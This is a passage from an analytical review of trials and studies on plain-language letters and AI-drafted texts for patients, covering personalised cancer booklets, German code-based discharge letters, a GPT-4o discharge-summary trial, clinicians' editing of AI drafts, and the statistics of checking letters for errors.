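| Anxious or borderline anxious after three months | 19% | 37% | 22% |

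In the trial by Jones and colleagues, patients used the booklets at home more than the material from either computer system. The personalised system did best on relevance and on whether patients showed the material to others. The patients' doctors rated 35% of the general computer group as having above-average knowledge, compared with 25% of the personalised group and 20% of the booklet group. This is hard to reconcile with the patients' own view that they had learned more from the personalised system. Three months later, 80% of patients said they would choose ten minutes with a specialist nurse or radiographer over any of the three.

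The researchers measured anxiety as a safety check, because some people feared that patients' own records would frighten them. They found no sign of this; instead, the general computer group remained anxious. Jones and colleagues suggested that personalised printouts might have helped patients talk with their families, which might have calmed them.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. In the general computer group, 23% of the patients did not complete the trial, compared with 13% of the others, and the anxiety figures cover only the 391 people who filled in all three anxiety questionnaires. A lack of personal information also cannot by itself explain the anxiety in the general computer group, because the booklets were not personalised either and the people who received them were almost as calm after three months as those who had seen their own records.

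Jones, Pearson and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of different forms of information produced for cancer patients*, tested the idea directly, with 400 people starting radiotherapy at the same centre. This time everyone received a printed booklet, in one of eight versions that combined three choices:

- The booklet contained either general information only, or information from the patient's record with selected general material.
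- Either the patient chose the contents on a computer, or the program chose them and produced a longer booklet.
- The booklet either did or did not include advice on managing anxiety.

Researchers call this a factorial design. It lets every patient help to answer all three questions. To test personalisation, the researchers compare the four versions with personal information against the four without it, so each group has about 200 people rather than 50. The GRASSIC trial used the same design to study booklets, peak flow meters and the organisation of care together.

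Patients with personalised booklets were again more likely to show them to others and to think this helped them discuss their cancer. But neither personalisation nor the other two choices made a major difference to anxiety, depression or the support patients felt they had. The longer booklets were more often useful to patients, but also overwhelmed some of them.

The analysis covered 325 people with breast or prostate cancer who had complete data. By the formula used for the smoking trials, a trial with two groups of about 162 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 20% anxious against 34%. This trial was therefore large enough to detect a gap like the one in the earlier trial (19% against 37%), but it could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. Patients showed the personalised booklets to their families, as the researchers had hoped, but there is no good evidence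 that this made the patients less anxious.

### German letters built from hospital codes

A larger trial in Dresden tested letters written without a language model for patients who had been in hospital. German hospitals record every diagnosis and procedure as a standard code. Doctors at the non-profit company Was hab' ich? ("What do I have?") wrote 2,720 adjustable passages in plain German, which software combined into explanations of 10,759 diagnosis codes and 13,908 procedure codes. In *Evaluationsbericht*, the evaluation by the Technical University of Dresden, Riemenschneider, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) report that a letter used about 17 codes on average and filled four to ten double pages.

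Doctors had checked every passage, so the software could not invent a scan or a dose, but it could explain only what the codes contained. The Herzzentrum Dresden's *Patientenbrief-Beispiel* (2019), a sample letter from the heart hospital that took part, warns readers that similar illnesses sometimes share a code. The team had also planned to explain each patient's medicines, but the hospital did not store its medication plans in a form the software could use. A letter like this could tell Mrs Hill about her irregular heartbeat, but the codes would not include her other four facts, which concern medicines, a blood test and a warning sign.

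The trial ran from June 2019 to June 2020. Patients with a planned hospital stay received either the usual letter to their doctor or the same letter plus a plain-language one for themselves, sent by post. A few days later the researchers sent everyone a questionnaire. According to the project's results report, *PASTA Ergebnisbericht* (2022), it drew on a standard 16-question test of health literacy, which asks people how easy they find it to understand and use health information. Was hab' ich?'s press release, *Patientenbriefe steigern die Gesundheitskompetenz*, gives the results for 738 patients. Health literacy was sufficient in 44% of those who received a plain letter and 32% of those who did not, and inadequate in 20% and 30% respectively. The press release also reports that 73% of recipients showed the letter to somebody else.

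The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides what Germany's public health insurance covers, and its innovation committee funded the project. In *Beschluss des Innovationsausschusses beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss* (2022), the innovation committee recommends working towards routine use but describes the effect on health literacy as small. It notes that the trial did not study health outcomes, questions whether the questionnaire was suitable, and criticises the lack of a measurement before the letters went out.

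A baseline measurement would have helped to show whether the groups analysed in this trial were still alike. Randomisation normally makes such a measurement less important, but the researchers expected to lose three quarters of the participants before the analysis. They also excluded patients whose plain letter went out more than 14 days after discharge, which could remove people only from the letter group. If hospital staff took longer to code complicated cases, this rule would have removed some of the sickest patients from that group but not the other.

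Researchers emphasised different results in two reports on a pilot trial by the same partners. Doctors at Was hab' ich? wrote the pilot's letters with some help from software, and patients answered a questionnaire with 47 questions. *Associations of an Easy-to-Understand Patient Letter on the Health Literacy of Patients* (2023) compares 242 patients who received a letter with 175 who did not, and finds no effect on overall health literacy. But a conference poster about the same pilot, by Voigt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2018), is titled *An easily understandable patient letter improves patient health literacy after hospitalisation*.

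The poster referred to particular skills, such as understanding information about one's own illness. Riemenschneider and colleagues report that results on three questions favoured the letters, by 0.13 to 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 4. That is about the same as one patient in seven moving up one step. With 47 questions, chance alone would produce about two differences that pass the usual 5% test, so three favourable results are weak evidence. The team used them as a starting point for planning the larger trial, which was reasonable.

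Hospitals have been slow to adopt the letters, although the software requires no extra work from doctors. In a 2023 reply to G-BA's recommendation, collected in *Dokumentation der Rückmeldungen*, the national association of public health insurers welcomed the idea but wrote that the trial had not proved the letters' effectiveness beyond doubt. Was hab' ich?'s *15 Pilot-Kliniken gesucht* (2026) offers up to 15 hospitals free use of the software for three years. It says many hospitals hesitate even though the benefit is undisputed, but the insurers' reply suggests that it is disputed.

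### GPT-4o and patients' confidence in Wuppertal

After a study in which doctors rated GPT-4o's cardiology summaries, Paul Rust and colleagues tested such summaries on patients. *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that recruited 128 adults from the department of internal medicine at a hospital in Wuppertal between 7 January and 5 February 2025. Half received the standard discharge summary. For the others, GPT-4o rewrote an anonymised copy of the standard summary for patients, and the treating physician reviewed it.

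The primary outcome was patient activation, which means the knowledge, skills and confidence that people have for looking after their own health. The researchers measured it at discharge with the PAM-13, a questionnaire of 13 statements. Patients choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark a statement as not applicable. As *The minimal clinically important difference for the patient activation measure* explains, a formula owned by the company Insignia then converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The score falls into one of four levels, which *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Co‐Designed Self‐Management Programme* sets out:

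| Score | Level | What it suggests about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 47.0 | 1 | Does not yet understand their role in their own care |
| 47.1 to 55.1 | 2 | Lacks the knowledge and confidence to act |
| 55.2 to 67.0 | 3 | Is beginning to adopt healthy habits |
| 67.1 to 100 | 4 | Actively follows recommended habits |

Patients with GPT-4o's summaries scored 9.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1). This figure is the median difference in scores across all possible pairs of one patient from each group. A gain of 9.6 points would lift someone from 50, in the middle of level 2, to almost 60, well into level 3. An earlier study of kidney patients found that the smallest difference that mattered to their health was about 5.4 points. The gain in Wuppertal is probably larger than that, but the confidence interval extends below it.

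The trial compared ordinary-language summaries with technical ones, as most of the comprehension studies did, so it does not show that a nurse's plain letter would have worked less well. Patients could also see whether their summary was in ordinary language, and some may have answered more positively because the hospital had made an effort for them.

Because a physician reviewed every text, the trial measured the effect of GPT-4o and the reviewer together. If the model left out Mrs Hill's instruction to stop aspirin and her doctor put it back, her score would reflect the corrected letter. The trial would support using GPT-4o in a hospital where doctors review each summary, but not in one that sends the model's texts directly to patients. *„Verständlich entlassen“* (2026), a German article about the trial and similar work, calls such proofreading indispensable for now, because models still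 invent facts and leave out important ones.

Researchers could help to separate the two contributions by keeping each draft and comparing it with the version the patient received, which shows how many critical errors the physicians removed. A second reviewer with the record and more time would also have to look for errors the physicians missed. No patient would need to receive an unchecked letter.

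### Scores that stand in for health

Health services would like to know whether a letter keeps people well, but this takes a long time to observe and depends on many other things. A questionnaire score can stand in for it if the letter raises the score and a higher score leads to better health. The Wuppertal trial is good evidence that the letter raises the score. As evidence that a higher score leads to better health, *The Mediation Role of Relatedness and Competence for Patient Activation* cites many studies in which people with higher activation had better health and used less care. But healthy people may find it easier to feel confident, in which case a letter that raises confidence need not improve anybody's health.

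The timing adds to the doubt, because patients answered at discharge, before they had managed a day at home. Someone who has just read a clear summary will naturally feel able to follow it, but may feel less able a week later with several medicines to manage. Brenk-Franz, Hibbard and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of the German Version of the Patient Activation Measure 13 (PAM13-D)*, also tested the German questionnaire on patients of family doctors, who are usually less ill than people leaving a hospital ward.

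Confidence can also be misplaced, as the comprehension tests suggested. Mrs Hill's activation score could be high even if her letter omitted the aspirin and the black stools.

Testing health directly would need a far larger trial. Suppose that 15% of patients return to hospital within three months, and that a good letter could reduce this to 12%. The formula from the smoking trials gives:

7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1056) / 0.03<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2,030 people per group

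The Wuppertal trial had 64 patients per group, too few to detect a realistic reduction in readmissions, so the activation score was a sensible outcome for a first study. The result is not evidence that fewer patients were readmitted.

Researchers could also use outcomes that fall between a questionnaire at discharge and a count of readmissions, and that can be observed within days. They could check whether Mrs Hill had her blood test on time, or telephone her to ask which tablets she took that morning. If 70% of patients have the test on time with a standard letter and 85% with a better one, the same formula gives a trial size of about 118 people per group. These outcomes are still proxies, but they record what patients did rather than how they felt. They can also reflect omissions in a letter, because a patient whose letter does not mention the blood test is less likely to have it.

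### One hospital, one model version

Each of these trials took place in one hospital or one region. That may make little difference to whether patients find plain language easier, but it matters for a system that depends on local records. GRASSIC needed an unusually good patient database, and the German letters could not explain medicines because of how one hospital stored its medication plans. GPT-4o might leave out different things at a hospital with hastier or less complete discharge summaries. The Dresden trial excluded emergency admissions and people who needed an interpreter, so it cannot show how well the letters work for them. The Wuppertal trial lasted a month in one department, so a few enthusiastic doctors could have strongly influenced the quality of the review.

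Evidence about a language model also goes out of date quickly. The Wuppertal researchers used the version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024 and recruited patients less than two months later, which is fast for a trial. By the time the paper appeared in 2026, newer models were available, and a hospital adopting such a system now would probably choose one of them.

Rule-based letters change too. Was hab' ich? has kept extending its texts since the trial and updates them when the code catalogues change each year. A doctor needs to read only the new and altered passages, because the software still produces the others exactly as before. A new version of a language model, however, can change any sentence in any letter, even if the hospital keeps the same prompt. It might write shorter summaries with fewer explanations, or leave out a kind of detail that the old version always included.

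The trial's result is still useful because part of it concerns how patients respond to plain summaries. If these summaries made people feel more able to look after themselves in 2025, equally plain and complete summaries from another model probably will too. The old version's error rate is much weaker evidence about the new one. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, but a hospital cannot infer that from this trial, because physicians corrected the texts before anybody read them.

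Repeating the whole trial for every new version of the model would be impractical. It would be cheaper to give the old and new versions the same discharge summaries and ask reviewers who do not know which version wrote each letter to mark omissions and errors. If the new letters are at least as accurate and complete, a small comprehension test can check that they are also as easy to understand. The hospital would need a new trial only if the letters had changed in a way that might affect patients differently, for example by explaining much less. Researchers need to keep the old model's letters, the prompt and the source records, because the company may withdraw the old version before anyone compares the two.

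## Clinicians editing AI drafts in daily work

The doctors in Wuppertal reviewed every GPT-4o summary before a patient received it. Researchers who study such systems nearly always call for this kind of review. How well it protects patients depends on what clinicians do with a draft on an ordinary working day, when other patients are waiting and nobody has asked them to look for errors.

Very little of the evidence comes from letters. Sheldon and colleagues found four studies in which models wrote new clinic letters, and all four used hypothetical cases. Most evidence from working hospitals concerns patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their doctors. When a message arrives, a language model drafts a reply, and the clinician can edit the draft or start a blank reply.

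These replies are only partly comparable with letters. They are often about 50 words long, while ChatGPT's versions of clinic letters averaged 348 words in Cork and Hopcroft's study. A patient who has asked a question will also notice if the reply doesn't answer it, and can write again, but Mrs Hill hasn't asked anything, so she has no reason to suspect that her letter left out the aspirin. Because a clinician can check 50 words much faster than several pages, good results with messages may not carry over to letters.

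### Uptake, editing and time

The hospital's software keeps the draft, the text that the clinician sent, and the times at which the clinician opened the message, began the reply and sent it. Researchers use these logs to calculate several measures:

- Uptake is the share of replies that clinicians start from the draft rather than from a blank page.
- Edit distance is the smallest number of changes, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a character, that turns the draft into the sent text.
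- Overlap is the share of words that the draft and the sent text have in common. Researchers often calculate it with ROUGE-1, using the draft and the sent text in place of a computer's text and a reference.
- Reading time runs from opening the message to starting the reply, and writing time from there to sending it.

A small edit can matter more than a large one. If a draft tells Mrs Hill to take 50 mg of warfarin and her doctor deletes the zero, the edit distance is 1. Deleting "Please do not hesitate to contact us." gives an edit distance of 37. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) makes the same criticism of similarity scores for medical notes, which reduce a whole note to one number and do not show what the clinician changed.

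### From a test to working hospitals

An early study raised hopes that clinicians could send many drafts as they were. In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Radiation oncologists judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited.

Clinicians used the drafts much less in daily work than the 58% might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 studies, only seven of which took place in live patient records. All seven used GPT-4 inside software from Epic. Average uptake was no higher than 20% in the pilots that reported it, although one of them reached 36% in a later phase that included nurses. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts unchanged or with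 minimal editing.

Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence that drafts save time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in reading or writing time at Stanford, though staff reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion after the pilot. A draft may make a reply easier to begin even if it takes as long to finish. Enthusiasm for a new tool could also explain the result, because the researchers compared the same service before and after the change. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 122 physicians in San Diego, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in reply time.

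*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study at NYU Langone Health, where 75 health professionals had access to drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The logs it analysed covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases in which they saw one. Uptake rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model.

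The median response time in New York was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, a gap of about 7%. But staff chose when to use a draft and preferred short, informative ones, so some of the gap may be due to their using drafts for easier messages. The model also wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more text to look through.

The Dutch figures are less favourable than they first look, because many clinicians deleted nearly all of the draft they started from. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from GPT-4's draft. Only 43% of the replies that began as drafts still had a word match of at least 10% with the draft, or about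 a quarter of all 919 replies.

| Median per reply | Blank page | Draft, less than 10% match | Draft, at least 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before starting to write | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing time | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of the sent reply | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster but began later, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. Total time did not differ significantly. Their replies were about 60% longer than those of clinicians who started from a blank page. The extra words may have been kind and useful, but the researchers did not ask the patients.

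The 10% cut-off is questionable. Replies below it had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58, which should mean that more than half of the words matched. Drafts and replies were similar in length, so the two counts of shared words should not differ that much. More than 43% of the replies may therefore have kept something useful.

In one exchange from Groningen, the AI draft said that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised the patient to send a sample after that. The clinician agreed about the three weeks but saw which test the patient was due to have, suggested waiting four weeks, and explained what would happen if the result was high. A model with the same information might have written this too, but the hospital had told GPT-4 not to give medical advice, because of European rules on medical devices.

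Models have since improved, so weak drafts may explain part of the low uptake. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with drafts by two hospital-managed systems based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had written each reply, rated the quality of Epic's drafts 2.95 out of 5 on average and the others 4.27 and 4.39. They also estimated that the newer drafts would need much less editing, but nobody measured editing time.

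### 146,000 messages at Dartmouth

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure how much clinicians would edit AI drafts without having them do the editing. They collected about 146,000 messages from primary care patients at a rural US health system, each with the clinician's reply. They set aside 144,000 for training models and drew test cases from the remaining 2,000. The hospital does not allow the models for live messages, so the models wrote drafts only for the test, and no clinician edited one to send to a patient. Dartmouth's July 2026 news article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, nonetheless describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

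The researchers estimated the editing instead. They treated a clinician's own reply as the text the clinician would want to send, and an LLM judge looked for each of its sentences in the model's draft. This gives recall, precision and F1 as in ROUGE, but for sentences instead of words, so precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep.

Suppose Mrs Hill writes to ask about her warfarin. Her doctor would answer in five sentences, and the model drafts ten, two of which match the doctor's. Recall is 2/5, precision is 2/10, and F1 is 0.27. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored similarly on 100 partly invented messages, with a recall of 0.43, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.26.

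Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that such a model would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%, but this is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new one. In the example, the doctor deletes eight sentences and writes three, which makes 11 changes. Deleting all ten sentences and writing all five would take 15 changes, so the two matching sentences save 27%. A doctor who starts from a blank page writes only five sentences, so by this count the draft more than doubles the work. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, so the draft could still save time, but the 26% does not show that it would.

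Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in Dartmouth's article that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30% of the text, and that editing 75% could take longer than writing from scratch. The group plans to measure the actual time in later work.

The drafts also contained much medical detail that clinicians would not have included. Three small models without special training assessed the patient's condition in 89% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of their replies. The models proposed treatment in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies, but asked about symptoms in only 2%, compared with 36%. When a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, the draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the clinician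 asked whether she could be pregnant.

Reviewers in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) also noticed a lack of questions, counting information gathering as a weakness in 52 of 139 drafts on general matters and as a strength in 42. This matters less for a discharge letter, which rarely needs to ask anything. Surplus detail matters just as much, because a doctor has to check every medical statement before signing, including the unnecessary ones.

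Training on clinicians' preferences lowered the share of the small models' drafts that included a medical assessment to 28% and raised the share that included questions about symptoms to 29%, both close to what clinicians do.

Dartmouth's article reports that some details were inaccurate, but the F1 score cannot count errors. It measures only how far a draft differs from one clinician's reply, and clinicians differ a lot from each other. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, F1 was only 0.24. Gemini therefore matched a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague did, and many of the expected edits would reflect personal preference rather than mistakes.

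### A good draft or a careless reader

Developers of general writing tools often count a suggestion as successful if the user accepts it. This is fairly reasonable for a sentence in an email, because the writer knows what they wanted to say and has to live with a bad choice. But when a doctor accepts a draft letter telling a patient how to take her tablets, a mistake mainly harms the patient. If doctors send most drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent, or the doctors may not be checking them.

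Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny. It can lead a doctor to approve an error, such as 50 mg of warfarin, or to overlook something the computer left out, such as the instruction to stop aspirin. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot, as they are for LLM judges. It also cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

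Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, compared writing with editing in a controlled study. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a draft by GPT-4o directly, and a third could tell the model what to change. One surgeon recalled worrying "Am I forgetting something?" while writing from scratch. Surgeons who edited directly instead had to scan a long text for faults.

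The clinicians changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon read in a draft that patients could wash their hair after one week. He would have told them two weeks, but he left the sentence because it was "not completely wrong". A log would record this draft as accepted, with an edit distance of zero, although the surgeon disagreed with its advice on hair washing.

The lightly edited drafts were no worse than the answers surgeons wrote themselves. Colleagues who did not know how each answer was written gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch and 7 to directly edited drafts. They also found the edited drafts more accurate and complete. The surgeons' own answers were very short, about a quarter as long as the edited drafts. Most of the drafts that surgeons left unchanged were therefore probably acceptable, even if a few contained advice the surgeon would not have given.

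The time spent does not show whether the surgeons checked the drafts carefully, either. They needed 52 seconds on average to write an answer and 28 seconds when they had a draft to edit. Almost all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged, since the ones they changed took 50 seconds. An unchanged draft must therefore have taken about 21 seconds on average, roughly enough to read the question and a 60-word draft once. Both a careful expert with an easy question and a tired one in a hurry might take that long.

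Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know what is wrong with the draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) describes such a case in discharge notes, which are closer to letters than portal messages are. The researchers audited 50 drafts and found one that mentioned a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from this draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in.

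One error and six doctors are far too few to estimate how often review fails, but the unchanged text was certainly a missed error. The audit also found omissions in six drafts. When the six doctors wrote notes by hand for those cases, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so most of them were probably unimportant.

Clinicians could also record their reasons for editing. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (2026) is the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents for patients. The treating doctor is to list every error in each document under headings such as factual errors, omissions and hallucinations. Such a list separates a corrected dose from a change of tone, which edit distance cannot do, but it contains only the errors the doctor noticed.

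### How often clinicians say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The researchers invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists and analysed 126 responses. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least once a week. Of these 56, 79% used it for referral or discharge letters and almost half used it for patient information material.

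These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the texts line by line before entering them into the record, and 64% of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or a missing diagnosis. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less (correlation −0.31).

Clinicians who had found a serious error checked 74% of their texts, while the others checked 64%. Finding one may have made them more careful, but people who check more texts are also more likely to find errors. If that explains the difference, some of the others may have missed similar errors.

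The 70% does not mean that the other 30% of texts went into patients' records unread. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages where they expect mistakes and skim the rest. That could be a sensible use of time if they know where the mistakes are. A doctor who checks every dose but skims the list of warning signs would catch a 50 mg dose of warfarin and miss that black stools had been left off the list. The survey cannot distinguish selective checking from carelessness. It also relies on what 56 people at one hospital said about their own habits, and people who check very little have a reason to overstate how much they check.

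The regular users gave the tools an average trust score of 44 out of 100, and 73% reported worrying about factual errors, compared with 77% of non-users. Stoiacovici and colleagues think people rely on the tools because they are useful under time pressure. If so, reminding staff that language models make mistakes will probably not change much, because most staff already know this. Specific instructions on what to check might help more, but only about one in five staff knew of any guidance from their hospital on using such tools.

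## Checking every letter before it is sent

The clinicians in Timișoara who used AI regularly said they checked about 70% of their texts line by line. Whether somebody should check all of them was already a question in 1997, when mail-merge programs wrote the letters. Reiter and Osman thought that mistakes were probably inevitable, because patient records and questionnaires contain errors and software has bugs. They set out four ways to deal with this and found none of them ideal:

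- A doctor or nurse can read each text before the patient does, as the GRASSIC team arranged for its asthma booklets. If this takes much of a doctor's time, the system becomes less attractive.
- The program can add general warnings. A tailored diet letter with a recipe could tell readers not to use it if they are allergic to dairy products. But such warnings make the letter less personal, which defeats its purpose.
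- The program can avoid specific advice. A smoking letter could point out that the reader spends £100 a month on cigarettes, or tell the story of a single mother who managed to stop, without telling anyone to take up jogging.
- The health service can accept mistakes, provided the program makes fewer of them than doctors do.

Leaving out advice would not work for Mrs Hill, because the purpose of her letter is to tell her to take warfarin and stop taking aspirin. A general warning, such as "check all doses with your pharmacist", would leave the checking to her.

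Before a health service accepts mistakes from a program, it needs to know how often doctors make them. In the comparison of consent information, the model omitted things less often than the doctors but hallucinated more often, so it would pass the test for omissions and fail it for hallucinations. The comparison also needs many letters when errors are rare. By the formula from the smoking trials, researchers would need about 4,700 letters from each side to show that a program with critical errors in 0.5% of its letters does better than doctors with 1%.

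Staff cannot review a page before the patient sees it if the system writes it when the patient asks for it. Reiter and Osman mention two systems from the 1990s that worked this way, Migraine and PIGLIT. A chatbot that explains discharge letters has the same problem. The hospital can test it beforehand and read the conversations afterwards, but no nurse can check an answer before the patient reads it.

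### What a clean sample proves

A hospital might hope to avoid reading every letter by testing a sample first. Suppose reviewers check *n* letters and find no critical error. If the true rate of critical errors is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

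(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The table below applies the rule to samples of different sizes. The last column assumes 15 minutes per letter, about the pace of the medical students who marked errors in the Boston summaries.

| Letters checked, no critical error found | Highest plausible rate | Critical errors this would mean in 100,000 letters | Time to check the sample |
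|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 750 hours |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The limits hold only if the reviewers catch every critical error in the sample. If they miss a third of them, 3,000 clean letters count as only 2,000, and the limit rises to 0.15%. The sample must also resemble the letters that the hospital will send. If 60 of the 3,000 patients took warfarin, the limit for patients like Mrs Hill is 3/60, or 5%. The count restarts at zero with each new version of the model.

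A large and well-chosen sample helps the hospital decide whether to use the system, but it cannot show that the next letter is correct. A language model writes each letter afresh, so Mrs Hill's may give the wrong dose even after 3,000 correct letters to other people. To find out whether her letter is right, a person or a program has to compare it with her record.

### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose a health service sends 100,000 letters a year, and 1% of them, or 1,000 letters, contain a critical error. If clinicians spend three minutes reading each letter, they need 5,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about three people.

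Three minutes is a short time to check a letter. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs about a minute and a half to read a typical clinic letter written by ChatGPT, which leaves a minute and a half for the record. In Essen, the minutes of the tumour meeting and the oncologist's letter to the patient averaged about 1,440 words together, so a doctor would need about six minutes to read both once at that speed.

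Reviewers also miss some errors. The number that reach patients is:

critical errors sent = letters × critical error rate × share that reviewers miss

If 1% of 100,000 letters contain an error and reviewers miss 20% of those errors, 200 letters are sent with an error (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20). The next table varies these assumptions.

| Critical error rate | Share missed | Letters with a critical error that reach patients |
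|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (nobody reads them) | 1,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 100% (nobody reads them) | 100 |

In the third row, the model makes half as many errors as in the second, but more of them reach patients because the reviewers have relaxed. Automation bias makes this a realistic worry. If 1% of letters contain a critical error, a clinician who reads 20 letters a day will see one about once a week. At 0.1%, they will see one about every ten weeks, and it must be hard to keep reading carefully through hundreds of correct letters.

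The share of errors that reviewers miss is the least certain number in the formula. One of the six emergency doctors missed the mention of a splint that nobody had applied, and reviewers missed about one in eight significant errors in the speech recognition notes. Neither figure comes from letters to patients. Pakull and colleagues did not test whether doctors would catch the errors in their letters during routine work, and they want such a test before any hospital uses the system. They also suspect that their specialists may have given fairly low estimates of the editing effort because they trusted the drafts too much.

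An overall miss rate also doesn't show which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose half of the 1,000 critical errors are wrong doses, of which reviewers miss 5%, and half are omissions, of which they miss 40%. Then 25 wrong doses and 200 omissions reach patients. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining dangerous letters would look normal because they only leave something out, like a letter to Mrs Hill that never mentions aspirin.

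A hospital could measure the share of errors its clinicians miss by putting known errors into a small number of drafts and counting how many they correct. If they correct 80 out of 100, they miss about 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 13% to 29%. If 1% of letters contained a natural error, finding 100 of them would require a second, very careful reading of about 10,000 letters. The software would have to block every letter with a planted error until somebody removed the error. Clinicians who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual, which the hospital may welcome.

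### Designs that leave less to check

Writing most of the letter in advance is the surest way to shorten the reading. GRASSIC's booklets worked this way. A letter like this to Mrs Hill might have eight gaps to fill, including the drug, the dose and the date of her blood test. If a nurse needs five seconds to compare each gap with the record, 100,000 letters take about 1,100 hours instead of 5,000. But the nurse could check all eight and not notice that a rule had wrongly left out the paragraph about aspirin, so the screen should also list the items in the record that the letter doesn't mention.

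A doctor or nurse reviewed the booklets in GRASSIC, so its success with severe asthma does not show that such letters can be sent without review. The German letters made from hospital codes come closer to testing this, since they required no extra work from hospital doctors. However, the published results cover patients' health literacy and do not show how often a letter was wrong.

With the Essen group's fixed format, too, doctors only need to review the freely written passages. Pakull and colleagues cite earlier work in which this technique also reduced hallucinations in clinical notes.

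In Essen, the format did not make the letters safe. The largest group of critical errors, 24 marks in 12 letters, came from poor judgement about what mattered to the patient. The model explained genetic changes that were irrelevant to treatment, left out options such as genetic counselling, or misdescribed the strength of the evidence. No format can prevent such misjudgements. The reviewers read about 14 free passages per letter and marked errors in 16% of them. The format does not show which passages contain errors, so a doctor has to check them all.

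Pakull and colleagues suggest a two-step design for future work. A program would first extract and verify the medical facts from the source record, and the model would then write the explanation from them. A doctor could approve Mrs Hill's five facts in a few seconds. The model could still garble a fact in the final text, but a simple program can check that "5 mg" and "aspirin" appear there.

**Automatic checks.** A hospital could also let software read every letter and pass only the doubtful ones to a clinician. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from tests of the checkers on other kinds of text. The best method for omissions in the study by Fox and colleagues caught 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the accurate ones. Suppose it did equally well on the 100,000 letters, and all 1,000 critical errors were omissions:

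- The check would flag 370 dangerous letters and 5,940 harmless ones.
- Reading these 6,310 letters for three minutes each would take about 315 hours instead of 5,000.
- The other 630 dangerous letters would go out unread. If reviewers missed 20% of the errors in the flagged letters, another 74 would follow.

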